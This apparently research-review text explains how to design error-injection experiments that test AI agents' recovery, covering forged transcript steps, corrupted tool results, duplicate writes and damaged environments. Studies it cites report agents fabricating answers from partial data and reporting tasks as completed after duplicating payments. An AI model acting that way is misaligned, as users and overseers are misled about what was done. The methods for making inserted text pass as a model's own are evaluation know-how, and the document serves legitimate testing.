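Any experiment that copies this design needs careful scoring. Suppose the true total is 40, the inserted answer gives 37, and the next number is 5. A model that answers 42 has added correctly to a wrong total, while a model that answers 45 has recovered from the error. Sinha and colleagues define accuracy at a turn as the correctness of the update, regardless of whether the previous total was right. Read literally, this definition makes 42 correct and 45 wrong, which seems inconsistent with the high scores of models that ignored their previous answers. Counting the two answers separately is safer.

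Inserted answers also have to match any reasoning around them. When Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, the altered answers no longer followed from the reasoning in the same turns. The researchers therefore used a program to generate matching reasoning, and errors in the history still reduced accuracy. When they instead removed the reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning.

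This experiment doesn't show how today's models would respond. It dates from 2025, and the stable results with injected errors come from one family of thinking models. In the same paper, GPT-5 could chain 2,176 additions in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet could chain 432, but that test had no injected errors.

The running total exists only in the transcript, so there is no environment for the invented answers to contradict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore classify the experiment as altering history without an executable environment.

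### Keeping only the injections that cause failure

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) inserts errors to test whether language models can work out where an agent's run went wrong. It starts from a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and inserts one error. It keeps only the runs that then fail. The resulting set contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, some with images or video.

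According to the *Who&When Pro* dataset page, each label gives the step, the kind of error and, in multi-agent runs, the agent that made it. There are 17 kinds of error in six categories: perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. In one run, an agent in a simulated house has to put a cellphone in a desk, and the label places a reasoning error at step 6.

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Liu and colleagues argue that regenerating a whole run, as some earlier methods do, can also change the steps before the error. Replay is meant to make the faulted run differ from the successful original only from the inserted error onwards.

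The filter makes sense for attributing failures, because there is no failure to explain when the agent recovers from an inserted error. If the agent fails, the successful original run shows that a different action at that step could lead to success, which is close to Jin and colleagues' test for a decisive error.

A single comparison can still produce false labels. If an agent would succeed in 80% of continuations from a certain point, a harmless inserted step would seem to turn success into failure in 20% of cases. Repeating the continuation with and without the error would expose many of these false labels.

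The same filter makes the set unsuitable for estimating recovery. Every run in it failed, so the recovery rate within the set is zero by construction. Rerunning the agent on the same injections doesn't solve the problem, because the filter removed many of the errors that are easy to overcome.

To see how large the bias can be, let $r_i$ be the probability that the agent recovers from injection $i$, with mean $\bar r$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across all injections. The filter keeps injection $i$ with probability $1-r_i$. If the same agent tries the kept injections again, its expected recovery rate is

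$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-r]}=\bar r-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\bar r}$$

For example, suppose an agent recovers from 50 easy errors 90% of the time and from 50 hard ones 10% of the time, so its true recovery rate is 50%. On average, the filter keeps the 5 easy and 45 hard errors from which the agent fails to recover on its first attempt. On a second attempt, it recovers from about 9 of these 50, or 18%. The bias disappears only if all the errors are equally hard.

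The filter can also bias comparisons between agents. It selects errors that caused one particular agent to fail, and another agent may find different errors difficult, so the agent that supplied the failures can look worse than it is. Feng and colleagues also kept only failures, so the runs they generated have the same bias.

An experiment that measures recovery should keep every run in which the injection took effect, however the run ended. It can exclude runs in which an inserted call changed nothing, if the experimenter sets this rule in advance and applies it without looking at the outcome. If $N$ injections took effect and a filter kept only the $K$ runs that failed, the recovery rate is $(N-K)/N$, so anyone who publishes a filtered set should also report $N$.

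## Whether the model treats an inserted step as its own

An inserted mistake tests recovery only if the agent responds to it much as it would to its own mistake. The agent may instead notice that it didn't write the step and treat it with suspicion. Or it may accept the step as its own but correct it easily, because it would never have made that mistake itself. In either case, the experiment would probably overstate how well the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

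### The same error under different roles

A transcript reaches the model as a series of messages, each with a role label that attributes it to the user, the model, a tool or the system (the operator's standing instructions). *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how much this label matters by placing the same wrong answer in two positions. The answer was either at the start of the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied in a new turn. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. The model stopped after the 3 when it was in the model's own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message.

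Let $A_m$ be the share of tasks that end with the correct answer when the error is in the model's turn, and $A_u$ the share when it is in the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$B = 1-\frac{A_m}{A_u}$$

and sets it to zero if $A_u$ is zero. The tasks were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems with a reasoning error written by GPT-4.1, and 448 mathematical solutions with genuine errors by language models. Across 14 open models that answer without reasoning first, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Since $B$ is a ratio, a fall from 90% to 45% gives the same value as a fall from 10% to 5%, so anyone who copies the design should report both shares.

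Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't start to on their own. An experimenter who ends an inserted step with "Wait" or "But" therefore does part of the agent's recovery for it. Reasoning models showed little or no gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, solved 91.6% of the word problems with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with it in the user's message.

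Tsui points out that the role and the position in the conversation change together in this design, so the gap may not be due to authorship. Continuing an unfinished turn is different from starting a fresh reply. A complete tool call inserted into an agent run falls between the two, because it carries the model's label but the model begins a new turn after the tool result. The 64.5% figure applies most directly to prefilled openings and may be too high for complete earlier turns.

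Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, compared more roles. They inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning as a new thought and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks in which it left the claim uncorrected, then told it to audit its reasoning. The claim stayed in the thought in all five conditions. In four of them, the model also received an exact copy of the claim before the audit instruction, as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", a calculator's result, or a system message labeled "memory". Another language model judged whether the model explicitly called the claim wrong in its reply.

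Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of them, at least one kind of copy significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. For two models on math tasks, they also checked the final answers:

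| Extra copy of the wrong claim | Qwen2.5-72B names the error | Qwen2.5-72B answers correctly | Llama-3.3-70B names the error | Llama-3.3-70B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| User message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Calculator result | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Memory block | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

None of the differences in final answers is significant, although 30 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Llama-3.3-70B's output never explicitly identified the error when the error appeared only in its thought, but its final answer was still right in 70% of the tasks. If recovery means finishing the task correctly, most of these runs are recoveries, and an experimenter who counts only explicit corrections would miss them.

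Repetition alone explains little of the effect. On the Qwen math tasks, adding a second copy inside the thought raised the rate of explicit correction only from 17% to 23%. The message role doesn't explain all of it either. When Chen and colleagues kept the system message but replaced the word "memory" with a meaningless string, the rate fell from 70% to 30%, about the same as when they put plain brackets around the copy.

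A separate test did find a large difference in outcomes. On math tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved, the model adopted a wrong claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from the user, a tool or a memory block. The first test used different prompts and selected its tasks differently, which may be why far more final answers stayed correct there. The model's resistance to outside claims was fragile, since one sentence telling it to trust the memory raised the adoption rate from 3.3% to 70%.

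Both experiments use problems that a model can check by reasoning alone, apart from a calculator in some of Chen and colleagues' tests, so they don't test whether an agent would reopen a file or query a database to check its own earlier step. They show that a mistake meant to be the agent's own has to stay in the model's role. Some harnesses move earlier reasoning into a summary or a memory block, which would turn the test into one of trust in outside information. A model's format can also make the design unworkable. Gemma-3 has no tool role, so Chen and colleagues could not present the calculator copy to it.

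### Whether models notice the insertion

A model may not take inserted text for its own, even under the correct role label. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games. They avoided harmful content because a model might reject it without suspecting any tampering. Of 1,527 questions, they kept those the tested model answered the same way across all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its visible answer, or as a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final choice.

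They measured two things. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance means that its final choice departs from the inserted position. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 were as follows:

| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but still followed | Resisted without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
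| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged text it had written itself. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the inserted text. The figure for reasoning partly reflects the method, because the experimenters had to put the reasoning inside a visible tag. Opus 4.5 cited an unusual format or structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging such text.

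Detection and resistance depended on different features of the inserted text. When another model reworded the insertion without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. The odds of resistance were about 32 times higher when the insertion argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it. Opus 4.5 seems to have abandoned the inserted position mainly because it disagreed with the content. This is somewhat reassuring for recovery experiments, where the same disagreement would lead an agent from 350 back to 400. However, an agent that returns to 400 because it suspects a forgery produces the same final report, so the outcome alone can't distinguish the two reasons.

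The evidence from agent runs is less clear. Wang and colleagues gave six models complete transcripts of software repairs, some their own and some by other models, and asked who had written them. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on its own transcripts and its accuracy on other models' transcripts, so guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% with its best wording of the question and 52% with another. Opus 4.6 scored 54% with the wording that worked best for Opus 4.5, but 86% when given a detailed explanation of prefilling.

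Some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had succeeded. Every faulted transcript contains a mistake, so a model may deny writing the inserted step because it is wrong, without detecting that someone inserted it.

These transcripts came entirely from one author, whereas a recovery experiment usually inserts one wrong step into an otherwise genuine run. In the closest comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced one turn in each of 198 chat conversations. When asked how likely it was that a given turn had been replaced, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn above an original one about 80% of the time. But when the experimenters simply asked 14 models to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. If an agent doesn't mention tampering, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed any.

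### Mistakes the model would make itself

Even if a model doesn't detect an inserted error, the error may be unlike those the model makes itself. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They compared the errors in about 1,500 runs by 12 agents with those in three training datasets, two of human demonstrations and one of artificially extended recordings. The errors in the datasets were mostly low-level slips that are visible at once, such as a click in the wrong place. The agents' errors were more often mistakes of planning or of judging progress, and some became identifiable only several steps later. The comparison concerns training data, so it doesn't show that every recovery benchmark has the same flaw, but errors invented by hand could easily have it too.

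Bu and colleagues built 1,216 test cases from real failures. Human experts located the decisive error in each failed run and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. At test time, the harness restores a snapshot, replays the repaired steps, executes the error and up to five further steps, and then hands control to the tested agent. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of the tasks when it took over right after the error, but only 33.5% when it took over five steps later.

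Like the continuations in *SecondChance*, these cases contain real agent errors. But most of the tested agents didn't produce the history they are given. The experts edited it, and the harness converts it into each agent's own format. The method makes the type of error more realistic but doesn't show whether the agent treats the steps as its own.

Tsui gives the main argument for injecting errors. When a model fails to correct its own mistake, we usually can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or just doesn't use it. If the model corrects an injected error in the user's message but not the same error in its own turn, it doesn't lack the knowledge. Injection also lets researchers control the type and place of the error, but the results may not carry over to natural errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught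 only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may well have been unable to recognize the rest from any source.

A reasonable compromise is to insert wrong actions sampled from the tested model, as Chen and Yuille's sampling method would allow. Such errors have the model's own style, but inserting them does not reproduce how often each one occurs. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the agent makes an error at step $i$ and $r_i$ the probability that it then recovers. If the experimenter inserts one error at each of $n$ steps equally often, the expected recovery rate is the first expression below, while the rate for naturally occurring errors is the second:

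$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i q_i r_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Suppose an agent makes an error at an easy step 2% of the time and recovers from it 90% of the time. At a hard step, it makes an error 40% of the time and recovers 20% of the time. Inserting errors equally often at both steps gives a recovery rate of 55%, but the agent recovers from only about 23% of the errors it makes by itself. The experimenter can correct for this by weighting each step's recovery rate by $q_i$, the share of samples at that step that were wrong.

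To compare agents whose sampled errors differ, the experimenter can pool all the agents' errors and test each agent on the whole pool. The experimenter can then also see how each agent handles its own errors and those of the others.

### Which hosted models accept inserted text

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the provider's interface determines what an experimenter can insert. In 2025, Tsui remarked that most closed models did not support prefilled responses and used mainly open models for that reason. Wang and colleagues checked 75 combinations of model and provider on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Their tests bear on three kinds of insertion:

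| What the experimenter supplies | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The opening of the final turn | 23 of the 75 combinations continued it properly |
| Complete earlier turns | All 14 models in the chat test replied to edited histories, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| The model's hidden reasoning | Some closed models did not accept it, so the experimenters put a visible reasoning tag in the answer |

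These results come from outside tests published in 2026, not from the providers' own rules, which can change with each new model, so it is safest to test the exact model and provider shortly before the experiment and record the date. Wang and colleagues sent turns that broke off mid-sentence, such as "I prefer coffee because I". A combination of model and provider passed only if the model continued the sentence in all three trials. Checking for an error message is not enough, because a model may accept the request and then start a new answer or repeat the opening.

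If a model doesn't accept a prefilled final turn, the experimenter can still insert a complete earlier tool call with its result. Replacing hidden reasoning with visible text is a poorer substitute. Wang and colleagues note that visible text and hidden reasoning are not equivalent, and the tag may reveal the insertion.

### Checks for the experimenter

The inserted text should match the model's style. Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions it had written itself, so having the tested model write the text is not enough. When Wang and colleagues showed it five of its own ordinary responses before it wrote the insertions, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two places. Resistance also fell, but by less. In an agent run, the examples should include tool calls with the model's usual argument order and amount of commentary.

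Experimenters should inspect the raw request sent to the model, because formatting can affect whether the model treats an inserted step as its own. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the evaluation software added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but Opus 4.5 received them and cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed its answers about authorship on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

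An unedited control shows whether the machinery itself changes behavior. The experimenter cuts and reloads a clean run in the same way as a faulted one but leaves the text alone. Two further conditions help to separate the reaction to an error from the reaction to a forgery. For the sales task, the full set would be:

| | Written by the model in this run | Inserted by the experimenter |
|---|---|---|
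| Total of 400 | Unedited control | Correct but forged step |
| Total of 350 | The model's own sampled error | Wrong and forged step |

If the agent rechecks a forged 400 more often than a 400 it wrote itself, it is reacting to the insertion. If it corrects a forged 350 more often than a 350 it wrote itself, a test with the forged error overstates how well it recovers from its own errors. If the model never writes 350 itself, the experimenter can use a different error that the model does make for this comparison, as long as the forged version contains the same wrong value.

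Questions about authorship should be asked in separate runs, because they draw attention to possible tampering. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its text might not be its own, resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. The experimenter can copy the transcript at the point where the agent would take over, ask the model in that copy who wrote the earlier steps, and then discard the copy. The experimenter should do this for all four conditions in the table, wording the question in more than one way. If the model denies writing its own 350 as often as it denies writing the forged one, it is probably reacting to the error, and its answers are weak evidence of whether it detected the insertion.

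## Replacing and corrupting tool results

A tool result always comes from outside the model, so altering one raises no doubt about who wrote it. The agent makes a genuine call, and the experimenter changes only what comes back. The altered result has to look like something the tool could return and stay consistent when the agent checks it. If the call changes data, the experimenter also has to decide whether to let the change happen.

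### The procedure

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies an injection by the boundary at which it acts, the condition that activates it and the operation it performs. For a tool result, this comes down to five decisions:

1. Select the target call by tool and argument. "The first read of a file whose name contains 'sales'" is a better rule than "the third call", because agents take different numbers of steps. The task should also require the target. Kraishan took the target for some faults from the benchmark's own solution.
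2. Decide whether the real tool runs. Running it supplies a genuine result to alter. If the call writes data, this choice also determines whether the data change.
3. Alter the payload, which is the content of the result, but keep its format valid. Kraishan's silent faults move a number by 20 to 60 percent, drop an item from a list or replace a field. A loud fault should use the text that the real component would produce, such as "database is locked".
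4. Set what happens when the agent repeats the call. A transient fault can clear, while a persistent one returns the same error or the same wrong data. If a silent fault returned a different wrong value each time, the agent could spot it too easily.
5. Decide whether other tools still return the truth. An agent that checks a wrong result needs to find either contrary evidence or more of the same falsehood, and the experimenter should know which.

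*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to name the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns a plausible amount but attaches it to the wrong store, while the source table remains correct. Checking that the amount is in a reasonable range won't catch the error, because the agent needs evidence that links the amount to a store. Some of the experiments also corrupt the results of the agent's follow-up checks. An agent can then answer wrongly either because it never checked or because its checks returned bad data, so the experimenter has to record what each check returned.

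The following pseudocode handles one fault:

```
hits = 0
cleared = false

function call(tool, arguments):
    if cleared or not is_target(tool, arguments):
        return run(tool, arguments)

    hits = hits + 1
    if hits < first_hit:
        return run(tool, arguments)
    if hits > first_hit and transient and random() < 0.5:
        cleared = true
        return run(tool, arguments)

    real = none
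    if run_real_tool:
        real = run(tool, arguments)
    shown = alter(real)
    log(tool, arguments, real, shown)
    return shown
```

For the altered read in the sales task, the function `is_target` accepts any use of the file reader on the sales file, and `alter` removes the last row. The experimenter sets `first_hit` to 1, `run_real_tool` to true and `transient` to false. After the first read, the agent's next call might be one of these:

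| Next call | Does it match the target? | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales file again | Yes | 120, 80, 150 |
| Count the rows with a shell command | No | 4 |
| Write 350 to the report | No | The tool's real confirmation |

The row count shows that an amount is missing. If `is_target` also covered the shell command, `alter` would have to change the 4 to a 3, and every check would then agree with the wrong total. For a loud, transient fault, the experimenter sets `transient` to true and makes `alter` return a timeout message.

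### RetryRealistic

RetryRealistic, the test environment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, applies this procedure to real components. Every run gets a fresh folder with real files, SQLite databases and a local web server that returns prepared data. The agent has eight tools for reading files, writing files, listing a folder, checking whether a file exists, running shell commands, querying a database, sending web requests and calculating. There are 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven depending on the task. Every task has a known answer and a second way to reach it.

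Each task names a target tool and, if necessary, text that the call's arguments must contain. The fault fires on the first matching call. After that, a transient fault has a 0.5 probability of clearing on each retry, and a persistent fault never clears. Most of the nine faults come from a layer between the agent and its tools, but permission errors come from the operating system because the researchers remove the file's permissions before the run.

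The researchers tested four models, running every task three times with each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known answer and classified it as correct, as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, or as an honest failure if it reported a problem or gave no result. Two other models agreed on this classification in 94% of a sample of runs, but in only 67% when naming the agent's behavior, such as a retry loop or a drift from the goal.

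| Fault | When the agent retries | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or otherwise partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same damage | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Clears half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Clears half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
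| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command exits with an error | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Clears half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

These figures include all faulted runs, even the 118 in which the agent never made the targeted call. "Fabricated" is too harsh a word for some of the answers. In one run, the agent received only half of the rows and added them correctly, but it didn't notice that the rest were missing and reported 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750.

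Agents rarely questioned damaged data. In 554 of the 609 runs in which a partial-data or malformed-output fault fired, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating the call would have returned damaged data again, so the useful response was to consult another source.

The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the choice of model explained 3.8%, so neither accounted for much of the difference between individual runs.

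The faults in the table differ in more than their content. They affect different tools and tasks, and some of them clear on a retry. The researchers therefore ran a comparison in which the tool, the injection point and the persistence stayed the same and only the payload changed. It covered 27 tasks, again with four models and three repetitions:

| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
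|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabricated answers as an outright denial. The gap was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% vs. 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% vs. 33%).

The rate of honest failure hardly changed with the payload, so the wording of a denial probably doesn't explain the 78.1% in the larger experiment. No tool can open a file without permissions, whereas an injected error message affects only the calls that the harness intercepts. The agents also weren't allowed to restore the permissions. When the researchers lifted this ban, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. So the agents seem to have failed honestly at least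 as much because they had no other way to get the answer as because of the message they saw.

The agent's prompt also affects how often it fabricates. When the researchers stopped agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing.

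### Faults before and after a write

When a tool call writes data, the same error message can appear whether or not the write succeeded. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier and the payment tool times out. The agent should try again if the fault occurred before the payment, but if the payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, trying again pays the supplier twice.

The experimenter sets `run_real_tool` to false to inject the fault before the payment, or to true to lose the confirmation after it. Either way, `alter` returns the same timeout message. Some writes, such as replacing the contents of the sales report with 400, are idempotent, meaning they are harmless to repeat.

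The agent faces a harder case if the payment is still in progress when the timeout arrives, or if the network delivers the request twice. A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries out only one request with that label.

| What happened | What the agent sees | What an immediate check shows | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Timeout | No payment | Pay again |
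| Payment made, confirmation lost | Timeout | One payment | Do not pay again |
| Payment still in progress | Timeout | No payment yet | Repeat with the same key, or ask a person |
| Request delivered twice | Success | Two payments | Attach a key to the original request |

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested all four cases on six simulated services. When a write's confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so Li graded the runs from a record of effects that the agents couldn't see.

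An agent can't always avoid duplicates by checking whether a timed-out write took effect, because the request may still be in progress. Suppose a write without an idempotency key times out at time $t_0$. In the first case it never takes effect, and in the second it takes effect at $t_0+\delta$. If reads show a completed write after a delay of $\lambda$, every check before $t_0+\delta+\lambda$ gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task in the first case must retry by some time $t_0+T$. If $\delta > T+\lambda$, it has seen the same results in the second case, so it retries there too and creates a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. When Li allowed keys on every write, duplicates of requests in progress fell from 61% to 9% in the four models tested.

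A comparison of this kind is valid only if the agent can't use the error message to tell the cases apart. Li made the messages byte-identical and then checked the agents' behavior. Their first action after the timeout matched in 87% of pairs of runs that differed only in the hidden outcome, and in 82% of pairs with the same outcome, so the agents showed no sign of distinguishing the cases.

Li also instructed the model to perform every action exactly once. Removing that instruction raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. An automatic retry inside the harness had a larger effect, lowering the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%, because it repeated writes before the model saw any error. Experimenters who want to test the model should turn such retries off.

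The number of duplicates depends on the tool as well as the agent. In *UndoBench* (2026), simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in all 400 trials of five unprotected workflows. The retries never duplicated the action in a database migration, because the database rejected the second attempt.

Scoring only the final state can reward luck. An agent that always retries without checking passes every time if the timeouts occur before the write, but fails every time if the write succeeds and only the confirmation is lost. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) uses both faults with the same error message. It counts repeating a completed write and abandoning an incomplete one as mistakes, and separately reports unchecked retries that happened to do no harm. *RetryBench* (2026) records the agent's choice once and replays it in each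 hidden situation that fits what the agent saw. A retry then counts as justified only if the visible evidence supported it.

The experimenter also needs proof of when the fault occurred. For a lost confirmation, the trace in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) shows that the service accepted the request, began work, made the change, generated a response and then dropped it. If the trace recorded only the timeout, the experimenter couldn't tell this sequence from a write that never started.

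### Preventing duplicates without knowing the outcome

A service that rejects duplicates makes retries safe, but the agent may still not know whether its original action took place. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measures these two problems separately. It tests the runtime, the part of the harness that carries out tool calls. Instead of running a model during the trials, Xu replayed the same 96 model responses, collected beforehand from 24 constructed cases, in every configuration, so the model can't explain any difference between configurations.

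Each response requested one of three actions, which were adding an alert, updating a ticket or moving a case to a new state. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost responses, repeated requests and failures to save the runtime's records. The target system kept a list of effects separate from the runtime's ledger. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

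In the full configuration, the runtime enters each action in a ledger before sending it and gives it a fixed identity, which lets the target reject repeats. After a crash, it queries the target to find out whether the action took effect, a step that Xu calls reconciliation. Three simpler configurations had neither protection against repeats nor reconciliation. The counts were the same on both platforms:

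| Configuration | Repeated effects after a crash or repeated request | Outcome unknown after a crash that followed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each simpler configuration | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full configuration | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full configuration without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the runtime never repeated an action but also never established what had happened. If Xu had counted only duplicates, this version would have looked as good as the full configuration. In another test, Xu removed the ledger and three related functions together. There were still no duplicates, but successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. The test doesn't show which of the four removals caused the drop.

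The original records didn't show whether responses had been lost or delayed, so Xu classed all 500 trials of these faults on each platform as unknown and planned a new set with direct evidence of each fault. Each simpler configuration repeated the action in 66 of 100 new trials, and the full one never did. All the repeats involved alerts or tickets. The target would not move a case twice because it checked the case's current state first.

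With its full protections, the system handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as it did in its simplest configuration. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its own records.

All the trials reuse the same 24 cases, so the evidence is narrower than the number of trials suggests. The agreement between results on Windows and Linux shows that the software behaves consistently, but it isn't an independent replication. The same team built the runtime and the target, and the paper is an unreviewed preprint without public code or data.

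### How the error message reaches the model

An agent's response can also depend on where the error appears in the transcript. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of error. After a temporary failure, the model should repeat the call. After an error that names a wrong value, it should correct the call. After a refusal of access, it should stop and tell the user.

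They presented each error in five forms. Four of them included a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Three of these also had a note that repeated the failed call and its error message:

| Failed call and result | Added text | Position of the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | None | None |
| Kept | Guidance | End of the tool result |
| Removed | Note and guidance | End of the user's original request |
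| Kept | Note and guidance | New user message |
| Removed | Note and guidance | New user message |

With 60 invented scenarios, this gave 900 conversations per model. The last two forms differ only in whether the failed exchange remains in the transcript. On average, removing the exchange lowered the share of correct next actions by 3.8 percentage points in the seven smaller models and 1.9 in the six larger ones. Woo and colleagues had decided in advance to treat results within five points of each other as equivalent.

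Removing the failed exchange had a much larger effect on the Llama models than on average. After access was refused, Llama-3.1-8B stopped correctly in 98% of cases when a new user message followed the failed exchange. It never stopped when the exchange was missing, wherever the note was placed. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when the error was left unchanged and in 100% when the new message followed it, but in only 2% when the exchange was missing and the note was in the original request. For the other models, keeping the exchange and adding a new message worked about as well as putting the note in the original request.

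Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, using one model from each size group. The larger model chose correctly in 57.8% of cases when the failed exchange was kept and 45.6% when it was removed. The smaller model chose correctly in 55.6% and 51.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models did much better with the note than with the unchanged error, but the note included guidance on what to do next, so the scores with the note measure how well the models followed advice rather than how well they diagnosed the error.

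An earlier experiment in the same paper replaced the failed exchange with a note in the user's request that reported the error but added no guidance. Qwen2.5-7B then retried after a temporary failure in 100% of cases instead of 37%, but it stopped after being denied access in only 30% of cases instead of 100%. The change made the model more likely to call a tool again whether or not another call could help. In a test with only temporary faults, this would have looked like better recovery.

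Better next actions don't always lead to better final results. On ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail, adding the note in a new user message raised the smaller models' success on explicit errors by 14.2 points, but it had no measurable effect on Kraishan's 24 tasks.

An experimenter who compares faults should therefore deliver all of them in the same form. The raw request shows whether the harness marks a result as an error, adds advice or deletes failed calls. Advice to retry needs particular care when tools write data. Woo and colleagues used only read-only tools in their controlled tests, and they warn that a timeout doesn't prove that a write failed. If a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, an agent that follows advice to retry may pay twice.

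## Corrupting files, repositories and system state

An experimenter can damage the agent's data, or the programs and services around them, while every tool still returns accurate results. Because the experimenter doesn't edit the transcript, the agent learns of the damage only through its own actions. This tests whether the agent can find and repair real damage, whereas an altered tool result misleads it about data that are still intact.

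### Kinds of damage

| Damage | How to cause it | What the agent encounters | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File content | Delete or alter a row | Plausible but wrong data | Restore the row from another source |
| Permissions | Remove the right to read a file | "Permission denied" | Restore the right, if the rules allow it |
| Dependency | Install an incompatible version of a library | A crash, or different results | Install a compatible version |
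| Reverted commit | Undo an earlier fix in a code repository | An old bug | Apply the fix again |
| Stored belief | Change a record in the agent's long-term memory | A record that contradicts the world | Correct the record |
| Service | Stop the database | "Connection refused" | Restart the database |

Real damage affects every tool that uses the damaged part, as the permission errors in RetryRealistic did, so the experimenter doesn't have to intercept each tool's access separately. But the damage can spread or disappear unexpectedly. Undoing one commit may break later code that relies on it, and a supervising program may restart a stopped service within seconds.

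The environment has to work before it is deliberately damaged. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. They found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some environments had drifted because outside software they depend on had changed. Without a run in the undamaged environment shortly before the experiment, an experimenter could mistake such a defect for the effect of the injected fault.

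### False information at the start of a run

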